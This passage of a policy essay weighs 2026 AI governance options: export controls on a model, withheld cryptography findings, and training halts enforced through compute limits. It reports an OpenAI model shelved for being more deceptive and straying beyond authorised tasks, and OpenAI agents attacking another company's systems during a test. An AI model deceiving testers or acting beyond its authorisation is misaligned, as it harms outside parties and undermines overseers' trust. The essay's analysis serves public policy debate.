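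Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, defended the action before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since officials might think even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

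The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that in three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department did not count remote use of software as an export if the user did not receive the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

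In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier company could release anything new. This warning is plausible because testers have found narrow jailbreaks for every safeguard in use.

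The government got some concessions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models, and that the department kept the option of reimposing controls. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

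On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's Sam Altman said publicly that the process was not optimal. Such requests are hard to call purely voluntary after June 12. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway.

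The episode shows that a government can get a model withdrawn worldwide within hours when a company runs it as a service. But that power can be imprecise. The order was directed at foreigners, but it also cut off American customers and the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their networks. The partners the US government approved got their access back after two weeks, and others waited longer.

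### A model and a discovery held back

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

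OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a fairly good case for restricting deployment instead of training. Nobody could have known how the model would behave without training it, the tests revealed the problem, and customers never got the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public waited only weeks for a better one. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A competitor with lower standards could have released a similar model, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not protect anyone from what it might do inside OpenAI.

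In December, OpenAI and Anthropic limited who could see weaknesses that their models had helped them find in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had told the US government about them. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but they announced no pause.

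Withholding a finding deprives the public of much less than withholding a model does, because everyone can still use the model for other work. But a finding can be harder to keep secret. The weights of a frontier model fill many disks and need expensive chips to run, whereas someone who understands a mathematical attack might explain it in a few pages. Another team may also find it independently, as happened within weeks with the PHP flaws. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing research, since nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

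The case for a short period of secrecy is still strong, provided somebody uses the time to replace the weak cryptography. Companies can push an update to a web browser in days, but may need years to replace the equipment in a power station. If the secrecy is likely to last only months, replacing the power station's equipment should come first.

### Rivals and thieves

A developer that withholds its model can't make other developers do the same. While Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners, the public could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI estimated was somewhat worse at exploiting flaws. The restriction therefore denied criminals only the extra ability that Mythos Preview had over GPT-5.5.

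The US government can deal with an American rival by applying the same rule to both companies, as it tried to do in June. It has much less influence over developers abroad. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, American restrictions on access no longer protect anyone from that capability, but they still inconvenience American customers. Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from running a small cluster in a basement, but more realistic for limiting how many developers can train at the frontier. The controls could therefore delay the first foreign model with a new capability, even if they can't contain that capability afterwards.

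Restrictions can also give foreign customers a reason to leave American models. After the June order, some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI. A European hospital that fears losing its American model might choose an open-weight one that nobody can switch off. If many customers do this, developers of open models get more money and attention, and the next American restriction covers a smaller share of the models people use.

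Theft is harder to assess, because nobody outside the companies knows how well they guard their weights. It becomes more likely as more developers reach a given level. If each of ten developers had an independent 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%. Selling a model through several cloud companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, may also increase the number of places that need protecting.

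Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that Amodei wants governments to crack down on both distillation and the theft of weights. That would lengthen the buffer whatever else governments decided, and it would burden the public very little. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would probably keep it secret, and ordinary criminals would then have to wait for someone to publish it. But hospitals and power companies would face one very capable attacker much sooner than they expected.

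### Harm before release

Restrictions on release can't prevent a model from doing harm while its developer is still testing or using it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Restricting public release can even increase internal use. A developer barred from selling its best model still has good reason to use it in its own research, and may use it more if its computers would otherwise stand idle. Customers and journalists would know less about the model than if it were on sale. A six-month delay in release might therefore lengthen the period when only the developer can notice that something is wrong.

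A government can extend its rules to internal use by regulating who works with a model inside the company. Under the June order, Anthropic's foreign employees counted as foreign persons and lost access until the exemption of June 26. Their loss of access had nothing to do with how safely they were using the model.

Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators would suit the problem better because they could see how a company tests its agents. According to Parekh, Amodei also favours capability checkpoints. For example, if a model could defeat the usual methods of confining it, its developer would have to certify that it was well behaved before releasing it. As Parekh describes it, this checkpoint leaves the same gap as other restrictions on release, because the model would already be running inside the company. An earlier checkpoint, before staff give the model internet access or let it work unsupervised,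 would also cover this internal use. A training halt would too, but it would also stop developers from building models they could have tested safely.

### Who gets the strongest tools

Even a restriction that works has a drawback, because it gives a few organisations abilities that everyone else lacks. Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Some of them sell security products, and early access to the best model for finding flaws could help them against smaller competitors. Non-members had to rely on weaker models or on a partner's goodwill.

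Starting with big technology companies makes sense because billions of people use their software. When Apple repairs a flaw in its phones, a small clinic benefits without using the model itself. Including the Linux Foundation helps in a similar way, since much of the world's software depends on open-source code. But nobody at Apple will check the program that the clinic commissioned from a local developer ten years ago. Once attackers have comparable models, that program may be the easiest target left.

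The executive order addresses part of this problem by directing the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Many of these organizations will also need to pay someone to run the tools and fix the problems they find. Anthropic's tiers for security professionals may help more people, because applicants can qualify through their work instead of waiting for an invitation.

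Who chooses the trusted partners also matters. Under the order, developers and the government select them together. A Harvard Law Review essay describes the June letter as secret and issued without warning, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it on June 16. The Miami Herald reported that the government had earlier put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after a dispute over military uses of its models. The newspaper also cited a person close to the company who said that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. This doesn't prove that the order was a pretext, but outsiders can't tell a sound decision from a political one when officials can decide in private which companies may sell a model and who may use it.

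Published criteria would reduce this problem without giving up the restriction. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could define the technical features that concern it and apply one control to every model that has them. Developers would know in advance whether the control covered their models, and a court could check whether officials had followed their own rule. The rule would need regular revision, because an ability that only one company has in April may be free to download by the following spring. After that, the restriction would keep the ability from almost no one except customers who obey the rules.

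## What a training halt would and would not prevent

Limits on release weaken as other developers catch up. A training halt stops developers from building new models, so its effect depends on which harms require those models and how soon they would otherwise have been built.

### Three crimes on one timeline

Suppose a single score measures how capable a model is. The best public model scores 100, and that top score rises by 2 points a month. The best open-weight model scores 84 and improves at the same rate, which puts it eight months behind, a gap within the range of real estimates. Automated phone scams need a score of 80, unaided break-ins at small firms need 95, and an attack that shuts down a country's payment system needs 120.

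Scammers in this example already have a free tool that nobody can recall. Someone who wants to break into small firms could try the best public model, but its developer might notice. Open models, which nobody monitors, score 84 now and gain 2 points a month, so they reach the 95 needed for these break-ins after 5.5 months. The best public model becomes good enough for the payment-system attack after 10 months, and open models after 18.

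A halt on training anything better than the best existing model would not affect the scams or the break-ins. The makers of open models could still train models that score up to 100, so they would pass 95 on schedule. The halt would prevent the payment-system attack while it lasted. A six-month delay on new frontier releases would move that attack from month 10 to month 16. Only a limit on publishing weights would keep the break-in tool from circulating freely.

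| Illustrative rule | Open models reach 95 | Some public model reaches 120 | Open models reach 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Month 5.5 | Month 10 | Month 18 |
| Halt for every developer | Month 5.5 | Not during the halt | Not during the halt |
| Halt for the leading companies only | Month 5.5 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| Six-month delay on frontier releases | Month 5.5 | Month 16 | Month 18 |
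| Ban on publishing weights above 90 | Not during the ban | Month 10 | Not during the ban |

Halting training only at the leading companies delays the payment-system attack by just eight months, from month 10 to month 18, when open models become capable of it. For the same reason, delaying releases by a year would achieve no more than delaying them by eight months. But with a release delay, the developer still has the dangerous model from month 10, so an accident inside the company could happen that early.

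### Changing the assumptions

If the leading AI developers halt training, those behind them may slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States leads China in raw capability by about four to eight months. But they estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

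A follower that needs twelve months to close an eight-month gap is moving at two thirds of its old speed. At that speed, open models in the example would reach 95 after about 8 months and 120 after 27 months. Halting training only at the leading companies would therefore delay the break-ins by almost three months and the payment-system attack by 17 months. The attack might be delayed even longer, because followers that had caught up would have no one ahead of them to copy.

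Delaying releases would also slow followers who learn from released models. If open models always trailed the public frontier by eight months, a six-month release delay would make them reach 120 in month 24 instead of month 18.

If developers could still improve existing models by 1 point a month, however, the halt would merely postpone the attack, because the best public model would reach 120 in month 20.

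How much time a halt gains also depends on how fast progress resumes afterwards. After a one-year halt, the public frontier would reach 120 in month 22 if progress resumed at its old rate. But if companies had kept buying chips during the halt and then progressed twice as fast, it would get there in month 17, and the halt would have gained only seven months. Lifland and colleagues call such unused computing power "dry tinder" and think it could make progress very fast once an international agreement dissolves.

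The example also treats each crime as impossible below its score and possible above it. In reality, the amount of harm depends on how many people use a model and for how long, and a halt might increase both.

### More computing power for customers

Developers divide their chips between research, training and running models for customers. If they had to stop training, they would have a lot of spare capacity. The simplest proposal from Lifland and colleagues is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside users. Auditors would then only have to check that the chips were serving customers, rather than decide which research was dangerous.

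How much capacity this would free is uncertain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates a milder version with a hypothetical company. Without pacing, the company uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers and 64% for research that makes models more capable. With pacing, it uses 51% to serve customers and 19% for that research. Customers' share would grow about 2.7-fold, or about fivefold if they received all the computing power.

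Companies would probably cut prices or relax usage limits to fill the new capacity. That could worsen harms that grow with use. In the earlier jobs example, wider use of existing models displaced people from four times as many tasks, and cheap AI agents would speed that up. A companion chatbot could keep a lonely teenager talking longer at no extra charge. Capacity would also be cheaper for hospitals and for volunteers who scan open-source code for flaws.

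Some advocates of slowing AI development want AI to be used more widely. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, proposes setting thresholds for risky automated AI research and encouraging companies that exceed one to move resources elsewhere. It recommends, among other options, that they put those resources into running models and developing new applications, to speed up diffusion. People who want a slowdown to protect jobs could therefore end up supporting a rule that helps employers automate sooner.

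A rule that reserved all computing power for serving customers would also need exceptions. The classifiers that screen requests would have to count as part of the service. Developers would also need some capacity to retrain a model that someone had jailbroken or that responded badly to suicidal users.

Lifland and colleagues describe other designs that leave more room for such work. In one, at least 70% of computing power would serve outside users and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so a company that used this research to improve its models would give its rivals the same improvements.

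In another design, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get to try each model before the developer's own researchers could use it for their work. Ideally the rule would exempt testing, but that exemption would have allowed the tests during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power away from customers instead. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Taking computing power from customers for extra safety research leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability but makes customers wait longer for better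 models.

In the baseline simulation, shifting capacity from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best of the tested rules that also cut capability research does at most one percentage point better. These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, and they concern catastrophe rather than fraud or job losses. Gan also counts every loss of service to customers as a drawback, though some of that loss would be a benefit where heavy use causes the harm.

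### Better results from the same models

The capability overhang would shrink during a halt as people found new uses for existing models. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that this would suit the leading AI companies. He believes their concern about safety is sincere, but he thinks rapid improvement has left them with several overhangs that slower progress would reduce.

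Thompson's main example of a gain without a new model is Claude Code. He had argued earlier in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 became compelling because Anthropic improved the *harness*, the software that connects a model to files and other tools. Demirer and colleagues credited the jump in programmers' output at that time to the better model. The model and the improved harness reached programmers at about the same time, so the study's data may not separate their effects. If Thompson is right, a halt would have prevented less of the jump than the study's result suggests.

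People and companies other than the model's developer can also build harnesses. Thompson built one, though he found it very difficult. He quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that Microsoft's harness will accept models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, including open-weight ones. A halt that applied only to model developers would not stop this work. Attackers can also benefit from it, as the NCSC found with the attack software that criminals used in autumn 2026.

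Developers can also get better results by letting a model work on each task for longer. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend on where the extra computation goes. If it goes mainly into answering users, open-weight models become somewhat less important, because a criminal who downloads one for free still has to pay to run it. That cost offers little protection when a task is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in on AISI's hardened test network cost only $168 in computation.

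Developers can instead use the extra computation inside the laboratory as part of a more complex training process. For instance, a model could run for a long time on hard problems and then be trained on its best answers. A halt would prevent the resulting gain only if it limited this kind of post-training.

Under a rule that counts only training operations, a model that stays below the limits can still do better on a difficult task if its user pays to run it for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines this problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would cap the size of training runs and require developers to declare smaller runs that exceed 10²² operations.

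A training halt that reserved all computing power for customers would make it cheaper to run existing models for longer. Users could then get better results from those models, which would partly undo the limit on capability that the halt was meant to enforce. Preventing this would require limits on how people run models, which would affect far more people than a limit on training.

### Finding the chips

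Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, wants to enforce a halt through hardware. He and his co-authors propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Nobody could use the new chips to build a better model, even after stealing or smuggling them. The plan would also replace existing chips, and Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them.

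For harms other than takeover, the approval requirement is important because a chip that runs only approved models restricts deployment as well as halting training. In the timing example, it could stop criminals from running a stolen or modified model that scored 95, as long as the model needed such a chip. It would not affect people who make sexual deepfakes on an ordinary gaming computer. It would also give enormous power to whoever approved the models.

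Koonin thinks nobody could verify a halt. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive material, but from the outside, an AI data centre looks much like one used for weather forecasting. People can rent chips by the hour, the methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, so Koonin concludes that a bedroom or a bunker can serve as a laboratory.

That is plausible for a small model, but not for a frontier model, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* points out that large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to rebuild the supply chain for AI chips. Koonin says a data centre that trains AI differs from others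 "only in degree", but inspectors can measure that difference, especially if they are allowed inside.

Even so, 99.9% may not be enough. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000. Suppose somebody collected them all in one place, and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours, and the 10²⁵ in the Sanders and Casar bill in about two weeks. (These numbers of chips are invented, and a cluster that large would itself be hard to conceal.)

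Fewer chips are also needed as algorithms improve. *Is a pause enforceable* raises the possibility that every such rule has a breakdown point, a size of training run too small to police. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every nine months, as it did for image recognition, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁴ in two and a half years. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict some AI research, but research is harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

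Limits that slow research without stopping it require closer inspection of companies. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log all their computing work, classify it and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips needs something like this, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips.

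In a fuller version of the same proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% limit on capability research might actually be spending 21% on it. That could still be a large reduction, but that much error would make a treaty between distrustful rivals harder to sustain.

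The objection to surveillance applies even if enforcement works. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said in November that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny.

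How much surveillance a halt needs depends mostly on the size of the training runs it prohibits. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would hardly affect ordinary people. A halt that had to prevent small runs would eventually require governments to monitor private computers, and then Hodak would be right. A halt with a high threshold and a fixed end date is therefore much easier to defend on surveillance grounds than an indefinite one.

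The alternatives to a halt also involve surveillance. To stop people from misusing a hosted model, its developer may have to read their requests and keep their data, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5. Inspectors enforcing a halt could count chips without seeing anyone's conversations. Someone who cares mainly about privacy might therefore reasonably prefer a halt on very large training runs to strict monitoring of chatbot users.

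Rules about computing power are also harder for a government to misuse against one company. Lifland and colleagues note that they apply equally to all frontier developers, whereas officials who judge each company's safety separately could punish one they dislike. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows why companies might worry about such treatment.

### When only one country halts

Once Chinese developers caught up, an American halt would mainly restrict American companies. Lifland and colleagues think slowing AI development domestically could add at most a year or so of extra time, while an international agreement might add years or even decades.

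Koonin doubts that such an agreement would last. He compares it to climate treaties, whose costs fall immediately on particular industries while all countries share the benefits. He expects the temptation to cheat to be stronger under an AI agreement because AI also brings military power. Democracies would comply in public view, while authoritarian states could break the rules in secret.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the disadvantages of going first. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China and argues that this advantage matters more as AI improves, because extra chips can run extra AI researchers. If so, the United States could slow down for a while and still regain its lead. But the same chips can run more AI workers across the economy, so an American strategy that relied on those chips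 could increase deployment at home.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also objects that halting and then resuming from a worse position seems like a blunder. He prefers choosing a speed that institutions can handle, but admits that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. A halt at least gives companies a clear instruction, though they may have strong reasons to evade it.

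### Using the time

A halt is worth more if defenders start work before the threat arrives. Suppose banks need 14 months to protect the payment system in the timing example. If they start today, the attack becomes possible four months before they finish. A six-month release delay would let them finish two months before the attack becomes possible, and a one-year halt eight months before, assuming progress then resumed at its old rate. But if they wait until a public model can carry out the attack, they will be exposed for 14 months under any of these policies.

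Supporters of slowing down are mostly thinking of how AI companies or treaty negotiators would use the time. Dan Hendrycks told the panel on which Hodak spoke that developers could spend an indefinite pause making models more reliable and secure, closing jailbreaks and helping to repair critical infrastructure. Of these, repairing infrastructure would help most against criminals who use open-weight models.

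Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They would use that year to establish a more durable policy, perhaps an international halt. Lifland and colleagues mention safeguards against misuse and economic solutions to job loss as other reasons to slow down, but only in a footnote. None of these plans includes work for a bank or an employment office to finish before training resumes.

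A government could add such tasks, such as funding repairs at hospitals during the halt or testing whether wage insurance reaches the people who lose work. These measures would help without a halt too, so the halt's added benefit is only the extra protection from finishing them before a more capable model arrives. That protection could be large for cyberattacks but would be close to zero for sexual deepfakes.

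### What a halt gives up

A halt would delay the benefits of the next models, including any new cures, and IFP says nobody should take a decision to slow down lightly. The loss is smaller if something other than the next model is delaying a treatment. Researchers may still have years of work to do on drug candidates that existing models helped them find, and clinical trials take time whatever model a company uses. Hospitals and laboratories also lose less from a halt while they have yet to make full use of existing models.

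Exemptions could further reduce the harm from a halt. Hendrycks would allow companies to keep training narrow models, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He also said that frontier companies other than Google assign few people to healthcare, because most of their revenue comes from coding. If that is right, stopping the largest training runs would delay new medicines less than Koonin fears.

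Hendrycks's other example of an exemption is voice models. This exemption makes sense if the concern is takeover, since a voice model is unlikely to seize control. But companies could keep improving voice cloning, one of the most familiar tools of AI-enabled fraud, throughout his pause.

A halt could also delay defences. Exempting safety updates would help only partly, because some improvements may need a new model. Koonin would rather invest directly in defence, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure and learning to detect hostile AI systems. A government can also do that during a halt, unless negotiating and enforcing the halt uses up the money and political support.

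Nobody has tried a halt, so whether one would draw effort away from present harms is mostly a matter of judgement. Legislators have limited time, and a halt might let them say they had dealt with AI while people were still losing money to voice-cloning scams. But a prominent campaign for a halt can also bring attention to fraud and job losses, and a single bill can address more than one problem.

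Public support for slowing AI does not show which policy people want. Krueger interprets the midterm elections as a call for a pause, and points out that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But josefely also describes acquaintances who know little about AI safety and support a slowdown because of job losses. If Congress passed a pause that required companies to use every chip to serve customers, it might speed up those losses.
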